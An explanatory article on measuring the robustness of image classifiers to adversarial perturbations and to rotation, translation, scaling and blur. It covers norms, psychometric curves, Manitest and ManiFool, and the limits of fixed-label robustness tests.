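# Robustness of image classifiers to rotation, translation, scaling and blur, measured with psychometric curves

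## What are adversarial robustness and a psychometric function?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its robustness is how well its labels stay correct when the image changes but what it shows does not. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied very small pixel changes that an adversary picks to cause an error, and they usually report accuracy at one fixed size of change. Psychologists who study perception instead vary the strength of a stimulus in steps and plot a person's share of correct answers at each strength. The resulting curve is called a psychometric function. Researchers can measure a classifier's robustness in the same way, by plotting its accuracy against the size of a rotation, shift, change of scale or blur.

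Three collections of labelled images recur in this work. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The widely used 2012 version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Adversarial examples

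A digital image is a list of numbers. An MNIST image has 784 of them, one brightness value for each pixel in a 28 by 28 grid, and researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a score for every class from these numbers and assigns the image the label of the highest-scoring class. The classifier is now almost always a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations. Training on labelled images adjusts the weights used in those calculations.

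Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a change a person hardly notices can make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. They named such altered images adversarial examples. Their method leaves the network unchanged. It picks a wrong label and searches for the smallest change to the image that produces that label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. In one set of illustrations, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The finding contradicted what most people in the field had assumed, that an image very close to a correctly classified one will get the same label. A fairly large share of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training images.

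### Norms and the budget ε

A norm measures how close a perturbed image is to the original. The perturbation is a list of changes, one for each number in the image, and the norm turns that list into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in the list, ignoring sign. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. For example, in a four-pixel image, the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4 and an ℓ2 norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

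The researcher then fixes a budget, written ε, and allows every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The denominator is 255 because computers store brightness values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Each value may change by at most eight levels, or about 3% of the range, but all 3,072 values may change at once. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for comparing robust classifiers, uses this budget, as well as an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet.

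The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different images. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by half of the full range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A claim that a classifier is robust "at ε" therefore means little without the norm.

Researchers originally kept perturbations inside a small norm so that people could not see them, according to *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They wanted a set of images that look the same as the original, but nobody has a formula for that. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that "visually indistinguishable" depends on human perception and is hard to define rigorously, so it uses the ℓ∞ norm as the most popular alternative. Modas (2022), in *Robustness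 and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the task of formalising adversarial examples ill-posed for much the same reason, and describes the norm as a proxy for perceptibility. The proxy is convenient because anyone can compute it and get the same value, and because a search program can stay within an ℓ∞ budget by trimming each pixel change that exceeds it.

There is also an argument for the ℓ∞ norm in particular. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an ordinary digital image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier has no reason to respond if every pixel changes by less than that. The argument is sound, but it covers only budgets below 1/255, and the standard CIFAR-10 budget is eight times as large. That larger budget rests on the looser judgement that the true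 label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues took their values of ε from earlier work that had chosen them on this basis.

The correct label may not always stay the same. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within the 8/255 budget. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fit roughly 10% of attacked images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the same budget is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs can pick out the altered images almost perfectly.

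More fundamentally, the norm of a perturbation does not reliably match how large the change looks to a person. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that changing the top left pixel of an image by ε gives the same ℓ∞ norm as changing every pixel by ε, although the two results do not look equally altered. The ℓ2 norms of these changes do differ (0.1 and 2.8 for an MNIST image with ε = 0.1), but the ℓ2 norm can also be misleading. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values, some of them by a lot, yet a person barely notices. Norm-bounded perturbations leave out such cases, which is the main reason for widening the definition of robustness to include transformations.

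### Accuracy at a fixed budget

Once the norm and ε are fixed, an image counts as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The share of test images that succeed is the worst-case accuracy, which most papers call "robust accuracy". Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The most robust had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a worst-case accuracy of 75.28% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The model therefore labelled 9,360 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly when they were unaltered. For 1,832 of those, an attack found a permitted alteration that produced a wrong label, which left 7,528 images that the model still labelled correctly under attack.

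Nobody can check every permitted perturbation, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact worst-case accuracy is in general intractable. The evaluator instead searches for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image, and counts the image as a success for the model if the search fails. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones could not break. A better search might break more images, so the published percentage is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack will make a model appear more robust than it is.

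The figure also describes a single budget. Two models could both score 75% at 8/255 and be far apart at 4/255 or at 16/255.

### An adversary's choice and a random draw

Suppose that 1% of the permitted perturbations of an image cause an error. The image counts as a failure in worst-case accuracy, because the definition above covers every permitted perturbation and an adversary needs only one that works. If the perturbation is drawn at random instead, the classifier is right 99% of the time, and the image contributes 0.99 to average-case accuracy. Croce and colleagues use worst-case accuracy for small norm-bounded perturbations and average-case accuracy for everyday damage to images, reasoning that no attacker is trying to change the answer in the second case.

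A classifier can be far more robust to random pixel changes than to ones chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits, with a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations found by a deliberate search reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 6% of that range.

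Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference with a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An adversary who knows the weights can raise every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, so that every change pushes the total in the same direction. With 784 pixels and weights that all have size m, the total moves by 784 × εm. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about √784 × εm, or 28 × εm. The adversary's perturbation therefore moves the total about 28 times as far as a typical random perturbation with the same norm.

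More generally, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the amount of random noise a linear classifier can withstand exceeds the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor that grows as √d, where d is the number of values in the image. The proof does not directly cover deep networks, which are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

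### The eye chart and the psychometric function

Psychophysics, named by Gustav Fechner in 1860, is the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Most people have taken part in a rough version of a psychophysical experiment by reading an eye chart at the optician's. The chart's basic design has changed little since 1862, according to Lansey, Sirivella and colleagues (2026) in *Description and Evaluation of a Visual Acuity Assessment Paradigm*. *Dampening Spontaneous Activity Improves the Light Sensitivity and Spatial Acuity* describes a modern chart with five letters in each row. The letters in each row are 0.1 logarithmic units, or about a fifth, smaller than those in the row above, and the patient reads down the chart until the letters become illegible.

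A laboratory makes this more exact by showing one letter at a time and repeating each size. Lansey and colleagues used 11 levels of difficulty and showed letters at each level ten times, in random order, for 300 milliseconds. The experimenter then plots the share of correct answers at each size. The curve is at the level of guessing for very small letters, climbs at intermediate sizes, and is close to 100% for large ones.

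That curve is the psychometric function. *The psychometric function I*, the standard account by Wichmann and Hill, describes it as relating an observer's performance to some physical aspect of the stimulus. Researchers usually summarise the curve with two numbers. The threshold is the stimulus strength at which performance reaches a stated level, and the slope is how quickly performance changes with the stimulus around that point. Two patients may have the same threshold but different slopes if one goes from reading fluently to guessing within two rows of the chart and the other gets worse gradually over six.

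The "stated level" is a convention, and the sensible choice depends partly on the guess rate. In *Learning to Identify Near-Acuity Letters, either with or without Flankers*, observers saw five letter sizes 20 times each, and the threshold was the size at which the fitted curve reached 52% correct. This is halfway between 100% and the 3.8% expected from guessing among 26 letters. The guess rate can also depend on what the observer knows. Lansey and colleagues point out that standard charts use only ten different letters, so a patient who knows this has a guess rate of 10%.

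Similarly, the top of the curve may level off a little below 100%, because people sometimes blink or lose attention and misread even large letters. Wichmann and Hill call these errors lapses.

### A classifier in the patient's chair

RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, proposed testing image classifiers in this way. They argued that an ordinary benchmark's overall score on a large set of photographs shows little about the conditions under which a model fails. In their procedure, the experimenter picks a transformation such as blur or rotation, applies a set amount of it to a group of images, records the share that the model labels correctly, and repeats the test with the next amount.

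Most of this carries over to image classifiers. The classifier is the observer, the magnitude of the perturbation replaces letter size, and choosing a class label replaces naming a letter. Accuracy starts high and falls, because larger perturbations usually make the task harder, whereas larger letters make it easier. The threshold becomes the magnitude at which accuracy has dropped to a stated level, measured in units such as degrees of rotation or pixels of blur. With ten equally common classes, the guess rate is 10%, which is also the accuracy of a classifier that always answers "bird". On ImageNet, the guess rate is 0.1%.

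A person can lapse because of a blink, but a typical classifier gives the same label each time it receives the same image. Its errors at zero perturbation are therefore consistent mistakes on particular images. Showing it one unchanged image 20 times, as one would with a person, adds no information. The share of correct answers has to be measured over many different images or many random draws of the perturbation.

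A classical psychometric experiment measures average-case performance, much like an eye test, in which the optician doesn't search for the one letter a particular patient will misread. Its closest equivalent is a robustness curve built from randomly drawn perturbations. A worst-case curve can use the same axes, but each point then depends on a search for the most damaging perturbation at or below that magnitude, and is only as reliable as the search.

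## How can the definition of robustness include rotation, translation, scaling and blur?

A 32 by 32 greyscale image can consist of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Shifting it one pixel to the right, with the column that leaves on the right re-entering on the left, turns every black column white and every white column black. The picture still shows the same stripes, but all 1,024 pixels have changed by 1. The ℓ∞ distance between the two images is therefore 1, and the ℓ2 distance is √1,024 = 32, the largest possible for images of this size. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, so a test within that budget never includes this shift.

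A two-pixel shift puts every stripe on top of another of the same colour, and both distances return to zero, so the norm doesn't track the size of the shift either. Stripes are an extreme case, because neighbouring pixels in most images differ much less, but ordinary images have the same problem. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots the distances for a shifted MNIST digit and concludes that small shifts can give large values of every norm.

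A bigger budget would not solve the problem, because an ℓ∞ budget of 1 covers not only the shifted stripes but every other image, including a photograph of a different object.

### The general definition

The wider definition replaces the added pixel change with a family of transformations, T. Each transformation in the family has parameters θ, such as an angle, and turns the image x into T(x; θ). A function m(θ) gives its magnitude, which is zero if the image stays as it was. Let f be the classifier and yᵢ the true label of test image xᵢ. With n test images, the two kinds of accuracy at magnitude M are:

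Worst-case accuracy: W(M) = (1/n) Σᵢ min { 1[f(T(xᵢ; θ)) = yᵢ] : m(θ) ≤ M }

Average-case accuracy: A(M) = (1/n) Σᵢ Pr[ f(T(xᵢ; θ)) = yᵢ, given m(θ) = M ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the minimum is 1 only if the classifier is right for every permitted θ. The probability in the second formula depends on how the experimenter draws θ. A rotation of magnitude 10° can only go clockwise or anticlockwise, but a shift of 10 pixels can go in any direction.

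Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly at every rotation up to 30°, except between 7° and 8° clockwise. Under worst-case accuracy, the photograph counts as a failure at every magnitude from 7° upwards, while under average-case accuracy it counts as a full success at 15°. The worst-case curve can never rise as the magnitude M grows, because a larger M only adds transformations to the test. The average-case curve can rise, for example because a handwritten 8 turned by 180° is an 8 again.

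Norm-bounded perturbations are a special case. Let θ be a list of pixel changes δ, let T(x; δ) = x + δ, and let m(δ) be the norm of δ. W(M) is then the ordinary worst-case accuracy at the budget ε = M. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) gave a definition of this kind, with a set of admissible perturbations, an operator that applies them, and a measure of their size. *Beyond Lp Norms* (Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang) used a single formula for 24 transformations, including rotation, translation, scaling and Gaussian blur, and gave each its own maximum, such as 30° for rotation. The cases differ most in their number of parameters, since an added perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 and a rotation has one.

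Some researchers replace the true label yᵢ with the classifier's own answer to the unaltered image. This measures consistency instead of accuracy, so a classifier that always answers "bird" gets a perfect score. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured both average and worst-case consistency. DINOv2, a large modern image network, kept its label after 97.6% of random shifts of up to one pixel and 95.9% of random shifts of up to nine pixels. When they searched for the most damaging shift instead, it kept its label for 93.5% of images at up to one pixel and 84.2% at up to nine. The gap between the average and worst case widens because a larger range gives the search more shifts to choose from.

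Both formulas assume that yᵢ is still the right label after the transformation, which no formula can guarantee. The magnitude at which the label becomes wrong depends on the task.

### The four transformations

Rotation, translation and scaling move the contents of the image. Each sends a position (u, v), measured from the centre, to a new position (u′, v′). Blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it, without moving the contents.

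| Transformation | Formula | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by angle φ | u′ = u cos φ − v sin φ; v′ = u sin φ + v cos φ | size of φ, in degrees |
| Translation by (a, b) | u′ = u + a; v′ = v + b | √(a² + b²), in pixels |
| Scaling by factor s | u′ = su; v′ = sv | size of log s |
| Gaussian blur of width σ | weight of a pixel at distance d proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²) | σ, in pixels |

A rotation moves the edge of an image further than the middle. At 10°, a point 100 pixels from the centre moves about 17 pixels, and a point 10 pixels from the centre moves less than two. The logarithm in the third row makes doubling and halving equally large, whereas the plain difference from 1 would give 1 for doubling and 0.5 for halving.

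The blur formula describes a convolution, which applies the same set of weights at every position in the image. In one dimension with σ = 1, a pixel keeps about 40% of its own value and takes 24% from each direct neighbour, 5% from each pixel two places away, and almost nothing from beyond that. The effect of a given blur width depends on the size of the image. A blur of two pixels can make a photograph 32 pixels wide hard to recognise but may be barely visible in one 1,000 pixels wide.

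### What can be undone

On an ideal, infinite image, rotating by −φ undoes a rotation by φ. Translation and scaling can be undone in the same way. A second Gaussian blur cannot undo the first, because it only makes the image softer.

A blur with σ = 1 turns the black and white stripes into two greys that differ by less than 2% of the brightness range. With σ = 2, the difference is far smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps, so an ordinary image file stores a uniform grey. Blurring a grey square gives the same file, so nobody could tell which image it came from. With unlimited precision, one could in principle recover the stripes by amplifying the difference, but rounding has removed it. A classifier that fails on a heavily blurred image may therefore lack the information it needs, whereas one that fails on a rotated image has mishandled information that is still mostly there.

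Repeated transformations also combine in different ways. Angles add, and scale factors multiply, so their logarithms add. For Gaussian blur, the squares of the widths σ add, as Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) show in *TSS*. A blur acts as if it scattered the light from each point by a random distance with standard deviation σ. A second blur scatters the light again, independently, and the variances of independent random distances add. A blur of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 therefore equals a single blur of √(9 + 16) = 5 pixels.

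Adding the same amount of blur changes a soft test photograph less than a sharp one. If a lens has already blurred a picture by 2 pixels, an added blur of 1 pixel brings the total only to √5, or about 2.2 pixels.

### Interpolation and borders

A rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on a point of the pixel grid, so programs work backwards. For each pixel of the new image, the program applies the inverse transformation to find the matching point in the original image, then mixes the four pixels around that point. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, gives the new pixel the value (1−p)(1−q)A + p(1−q)B + (1−p)qC + pqD, where A and B are the values of the upper two pixels, C and D are the values of the lower two, and the point lies a fraction p of the way across and q of the way down.

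This mixing slightly blurs the image. If the stripes move by half a pixel, each new pixel is the average of a black one and a white one, and the whole image turns grey. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out that, because of this mixing, rotating an image and then rotating it back does not restore the original. Likewise, Li and colleagues show that rotating an image twice by 15° gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30°.

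An experimenter should therefore rotate the original image for each point on a curve, because rotating an already rotated image would add more blur. Even then, part of any drop in accuracy between 0° and 1° may come from interpolation, which the unrotated image doesn't go through.

The frame causes a second problem because a square image turned by 30° within it leaves about 15% of it empty at the corners, and the program has to fill that space. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, normally used black, but also tried mirrored image content and a larger black canvas that keeps the corners from being cut off. Black filling also makes shifts irreversible. An image moved three pixels to the right and then three to the left ends up with a black strip three pixels wide.

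Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, compared four ways of making a one-pixel change to ImageNet photographs:

- They cut a square out of the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and moved the cut by one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph so that its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224 by 224 background, and moved it by one pixel.
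- They did the same but filled the background with colours that continued the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place on black and enlarged it by one pixel.

The first two methods gave very different results. One trained version of ResNet-50, a widely used network, changed its label for about 6% of images with the moving cut and 20% with the black background. Another trained version changed its label for 14% and 29%. Some of the difference may come from the shrinking, since the networks had not trained on small photographs surrounded by black. But the cut also has a weakness, because it removes part of the picture and leaves the two versions with slightly different content at the edges. Calling a test a "one-pixel shift" therefore does not describe it completely.

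### Cyclic and realistic shifts

The stripe example used a cyclic shift, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. This leaves no gaps to fill and loses no pixels, so it can be undone exactly. But no camera produces such a shift, because when a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture and a new part enters on the opposite side. Shifman and Weiss imitate this by resizing a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and moving a 224 by 224 window across it.

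The distinction between cyclic shifts and other translations matters because some networks have a built-in guarantee for cyclic shifts only. Many networks shrink the image by keeping only every second value in certain layers. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a detector that responds only when a feature is exactly at its centre. If the network keeps only the even positions, it detects a feature on an even pixel but misses the same feature one pixel further on. One network they studied shrinks the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so they expected its output to stay exactly the same for only 1 in 3,600 shifts.

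Engineers can redesign these layers so that a cyclic shift never changes the output. Shifman and Weiss tested one such network, AFC, with realistic shifts, and the worst one-pixel shift changed its label for 2.7% of images. When they used the network's internal description of each photograph to find the most similar other photograph of the same class, the worst one-pixel shift changed the result for about 10%. A network that is perfectly robust to cyclic shifts can therefore still fail on the shifts a camera would produce. Testing realistic shifts requires extra image beyond the edge of the frame, which CIFAR-10 photographs don't have, so experimenters who use CIFAR-10 have to crop, fill or wrap around.

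### Manitest

The general definition measures how many images a classifier still labels correctly at a given magnitude. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) instead measured how far each image must be transformed before the classifier's label changes. They called the average of these smallest distances the invariance score. The distances also give the worst-case curve W(M), which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly before any transformation and whose smallest distance is greater than M.

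They wanted to combine shifts, rotations and changes of scale, so they needed a single distance for all of them. The difference between two sets of parameters was unsuitable because it adds pixels to degrees. The ℓ2 distance between the two images was also unsuitable because once a white object on a black background no longer overlaps its old position, moving or turning it further does not increase the distance.

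Fawzi and Frossard solved this by measuring distance along the curved surface that all the transformed versions of an image form in the space of possible images. They added up the ℓ2 lengths of tiny steps along this surface from the original to the transformed version, and took the shortest such path. If a single white pixel on a black background moves by 1 pixel or by 10, the direct ℓ2 distance is √2 either way. Along the surface, each pixel of movement adds √2, so the path for the 10-pixel shift is ten times as long as for the 1-pixel shift. For the stripes, a two-pixel shift has a direct distance of 0 and a path length of 64. They then divided the path length by the norm of the original image to make bright and dark images comparable.

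Manitest finds the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's label. It lays a grid over the transformation parameters, with steps of half a pixel for translation, 9° for rotation and 0.1 for scale. It then runs the classifier at each grid point, in order of distance from the original image, and stops when the label changes. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

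Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, even among classifiers that are about equally accurate. On MNIST, a small neural network and a classifier built on fixed mathematical filters had error rates of 0.7% and 0.8%, but their invariance scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a network reduced its error only from 25.0% to 22.7%, but raised its invariance score substantially.

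### ManiFool

Manitest was too slow for large networks. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) kept the distance along the surface but replaced the grid with a guided search called ManiFool. At each step, ManiFool computes which pixel changes would most reduce the classifier's confidence in its original label. It keeps only the part of those changes that a small rotation, shift or other permitted transformation could produce, applies that transformation, and repeats until the label changes.

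With shifts, rotations and scaling combined, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per MNIST image and Manitest took 29.5, but their robustness scores were nearly equal, at 1.26 and 1.25. For shifts alone, ManiFool gave 1.68 and Manitest 1.54. ManiFool's figure was higher because it missed some smaller transformations that also changed the label, so it made the classifier look about 9% more robust than Manitest did. Engstrom and colleagues later questioned such guided searches for rotations and shifts more broadly, because these searches can get stuck before reaching the worst case.

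Kanbak and colleagues also defined a score for random transformations, the smallest distance at which at least half of the transformed images change label. This distance is a psychometric threshold. To find it, they applied ten random transformations at each distance to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and plotted the share of changed labels against distance. Networks that did well in the worst case mostly did well on random transformations too, but the two rankings were not identical. A comparison of models therefore has to specify whether it measures robustness to random or worst-case transformations.

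### Semantic adversarial examples

Hosseini and Poovendran, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit on the size of the change. They looked for an altered image x* that people classify as before, Ω(x*) = Ω(x), but the classifier does not, f(x*) ≠ f(x), where Ω stands for human vision. This is close to what robustness is supposed to mean, but no program can compute Ω. They therefore chose a change they expected people to tolerate, shifting the hue and colourfulness of all pixels by the same amounts and leaving brightness values alone, reasoning that people name objects by shape more than by colour.

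A search over up to 1,000 random colour shifts per CIFAR-10 image reduced the accuracy of the VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random change of hue fooled it on more than 14% of images, so most of the drop came from the repeated search. The accuracy of a model trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so the training gave it almost no protection against colour shifts.

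The evidence that people would still give the original label is weaker. Hosseini and Poovendran rely on the research on shape and on example pictures, and report no test with human labellers. Their approach also gives a single accuracy value, because it has no magnitude to plot accuracy against.

### One magnitude for several transformations

A curve for rotation alone can use degrees, but a curve for rotation and shift together needs a rule for how many degrees count as one pixel. The simplest rule gives each parameter its own limit. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Increasing these limits together from zero gives a single scale, with 15° and 1.5 pixels allowed at the halfway point. The curve then depends on the choice to pair 30° with 3 pixels, and a different pairing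 could rank two models differently.

The order of the changes also matters. If an object at the centre of an image moves 10 pixels to the right and the image then rotates by 90°, the object ends up directly above or below the centre. If the rotation comes first, the object ends up to the right of the centre. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) sets a separate interval for each of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and lets the attack choose the order too. *CARBEN* (2022), an interactive demonstration, lets users see how changing the order alters a model's prediction.

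Another option is to measure how far the contents of the image move. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) limits how far any pixel may move. On a 32 by 32 image, a rotation of 5° moves the corner pixels by about 1.9 pixels and an enlargement of 9% moves them by about 2, so both are close to a shift of 2 pixels. This scale is easy to interpret and treats rotation, translation and scaling alike. However, if every pixel can move independently, small movements in conflicting directions can make an image look unnatural. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) therefore also requires neighbouring pixels to move in similar ways.

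Distance travelled can't measure blur, because blur doesn't move anything. The path length from Manitest could in principle include blur, since a path can pass through blurred images, but it still measures changes in pixel values, so the same shift scores higher on a high-contrast image. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a learned distance called LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images. LPIPS can compare a rotation with a blur or a change of colour, but its values depend on the network used, which may have the same blind spots as the classifier under test.

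## When does a transformation stop preserving the class?

A handwritten 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9. Worst-case and average-case accuracy both use 6 as the correct label at every angle, so a classifier that reads the upside-down digit as a 9, as people do, is counted as wrong. An upside-down truck is still a truck, but the right answer for an upside-down 6 depends on the task. If a machine reads postcodes on envelopes that may arrive upside down, the correct label is still the digit the writer intended.

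Blur removes evidence for one class without creating evidence for another. ImageNet has separate classes for Norfolk and Norwich terriers, which differ mainly in their ears. The Norfolk's fold over and the Norwich's stand up. If a blur is wide enough to hide the ears, the picture fits both classes, and even a perfect observer could only guess between them. The same blur would preserve the class in CIFAR-10, where both breeds are labeled as dogs.

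Shifts and enlargements can push the object out of the frame. An MNIST digit fits in a box of about 20 by 20 pixels in the middle of a 28 by 28 image. If the digit fills the box, a shift of 4 pixels keeps it whole, a shift of 14 cuts off half of it, and a shift of 24 leaves an empty frame. A narrow 1 that is only 4 pixels wide can move 12 pixels sideways before any of it is cut off. Enlarging a full-sized digit by a factor of more than 1.4 cuts off its edges.

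The safe range therefore depends on both the image and the list of classes. A single limit for a whole test set excludes harmless transformations of some images or allows harmful ones of others, and usually does both.

### Who decides the true label

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, defines adversarial examples on the assumption that the label stays fixed, as Hosseini and Poovendran had done. Both definitions rely on an oracle that gives every image its true label. Hosseini and Poovendran used human vision, whereas Borji's oracle is expert judgement or an accurate physical measurement, and explicitly not the average person. The two oracles can disagree because human vision also fails under extreme rotation, scaling or blur. A photograph of an object that most people cannot identify may still contain enough detail for an expert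 to do so.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, allow the oracle to assign no label to an image. This distinguishes the upside-down 6, which gets a new label, from the empty frame, which gets none.

### Excess sensitivity and excess invariance

A classifier can be excessively sensitive, changing its answer when the true class has stayed the same, or excessively invariant, keeping its answer when the true class has changed. Ordinary robustness tests measure only excess sensitivity. A classifier that always answers "bird" is the extreme case of excess invariance. Its low clean accuracy reveals the problem, but a classifier with excellent clean accuracy can also be excessively invariant.

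In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed this with an artificial task. The classifier has to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies at distance 1 or 1.3 from the centre. It computes the distance using only 490 of the coordinates. Its accuracy on test points is still close to 100%, because the ten coordinates it ignores normally contribute only about 2% of the squared distance.

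An attacker can take a point at distance 1 and increase only the ignored coordinates until the distance is 1.3, which changes the class without changing the classifier's answer. The attacker can also change the answer while preserving the class, by taking a point at distance 1.3, shrinking the 490 coordinates the classifier uses and enlarging the ignored ones to keep the distance at 1.3. Both errors occur because the classifier ignores some coordinates, but each attack works on only one of the two classes. A test for excess sensitivity alone would miss the errors that start from points at distance 1.

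Their other example is a classifier that first rounds every MNIST pixel to black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. Most pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of less than 0.5 rarely changes the network's input. This makes the classifier very robust by the usual measure. But an attacker can add a grey stroke of brightness 0.45 that turns a 1 into a 4 for any human reader, and the rounding removes the stroke before the image reaches the network.

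### Why one budget cannot prevent both errors

Tramèr and colleagues gave a general argument that, for some images, a limit on the norm of perturbations cannot separate those that keep the true label from those that change it. Let ε* be the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of such an image. Another perturbation with a norm larger than ε* keeps the label. If a test's limit is ε* or less, a classifier can pass the test and still fail on that larger perturbation. If the limit is larger than ε*, the test requires the classifier to give the old label to an image that now belongs to another class.

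A better distance would solve the problem only if every image of x's own class were closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could store a single example of each class and correctly classify any new image by giving it the label of its nearest example. Conversely, with a perfect classifier, one could define the distance as 0 for two images of the same class and 1 otherwise. The proof applies to any distance between images, including the path length in Manitest and learned distances such as LPIPS.

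### MNIST digits that change class within the budget

To test this on real classifiers, the researchers needed small perturbations that change what people see. For each MNIST digit, their program searched the training images of other classes for the closest match. It could rotate those images by up to 20°, shift them by up to 6 pixels, resize them by up to 50% and slant them slightly. The researchers assumed that none of this changes a digit's class, checked the assumption with people and dropped the cases where it was wrong. The program then altered the original digit to resemble its match, within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

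Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original. The table gives the success rates and, for the successful images only, how often two classifiers agreed with the people. Binary-ABS was designed for robustness and has a reported worst-case accuracy of 60% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4.

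| Attack | People changed the label | Ordinary network agreed with people | Binary-ABS agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (about 26 of 784) | 55% | 80% | 47% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. When the budget was 0.4, people gave 88% of them a different label, so the program had missed many possible class changes.

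One model had a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted perturbation can change the model's answer. The certificate covered 87% of the MNIST test images at a budget of 0.4. The model gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, but its labels matched people's labels for only 63%. On the handmade digits, they matched for 12%, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the old label for images that now show a different digit.

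Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than a network without adversarial training.

The evidence that robust models do worse is weaker than the evidence that labels change. The comparisons in the table's last two rows use about 21 and 37 images. The results also depend on the choice of ordinary network. In the earlier paper, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that their ordinary network agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel images, slightly below one robust model's 58%. The ordinary network agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images. Their summary gives success rates of 55% and 21%, but their description of the 70% rule gives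 48 and 14 images out of 100.

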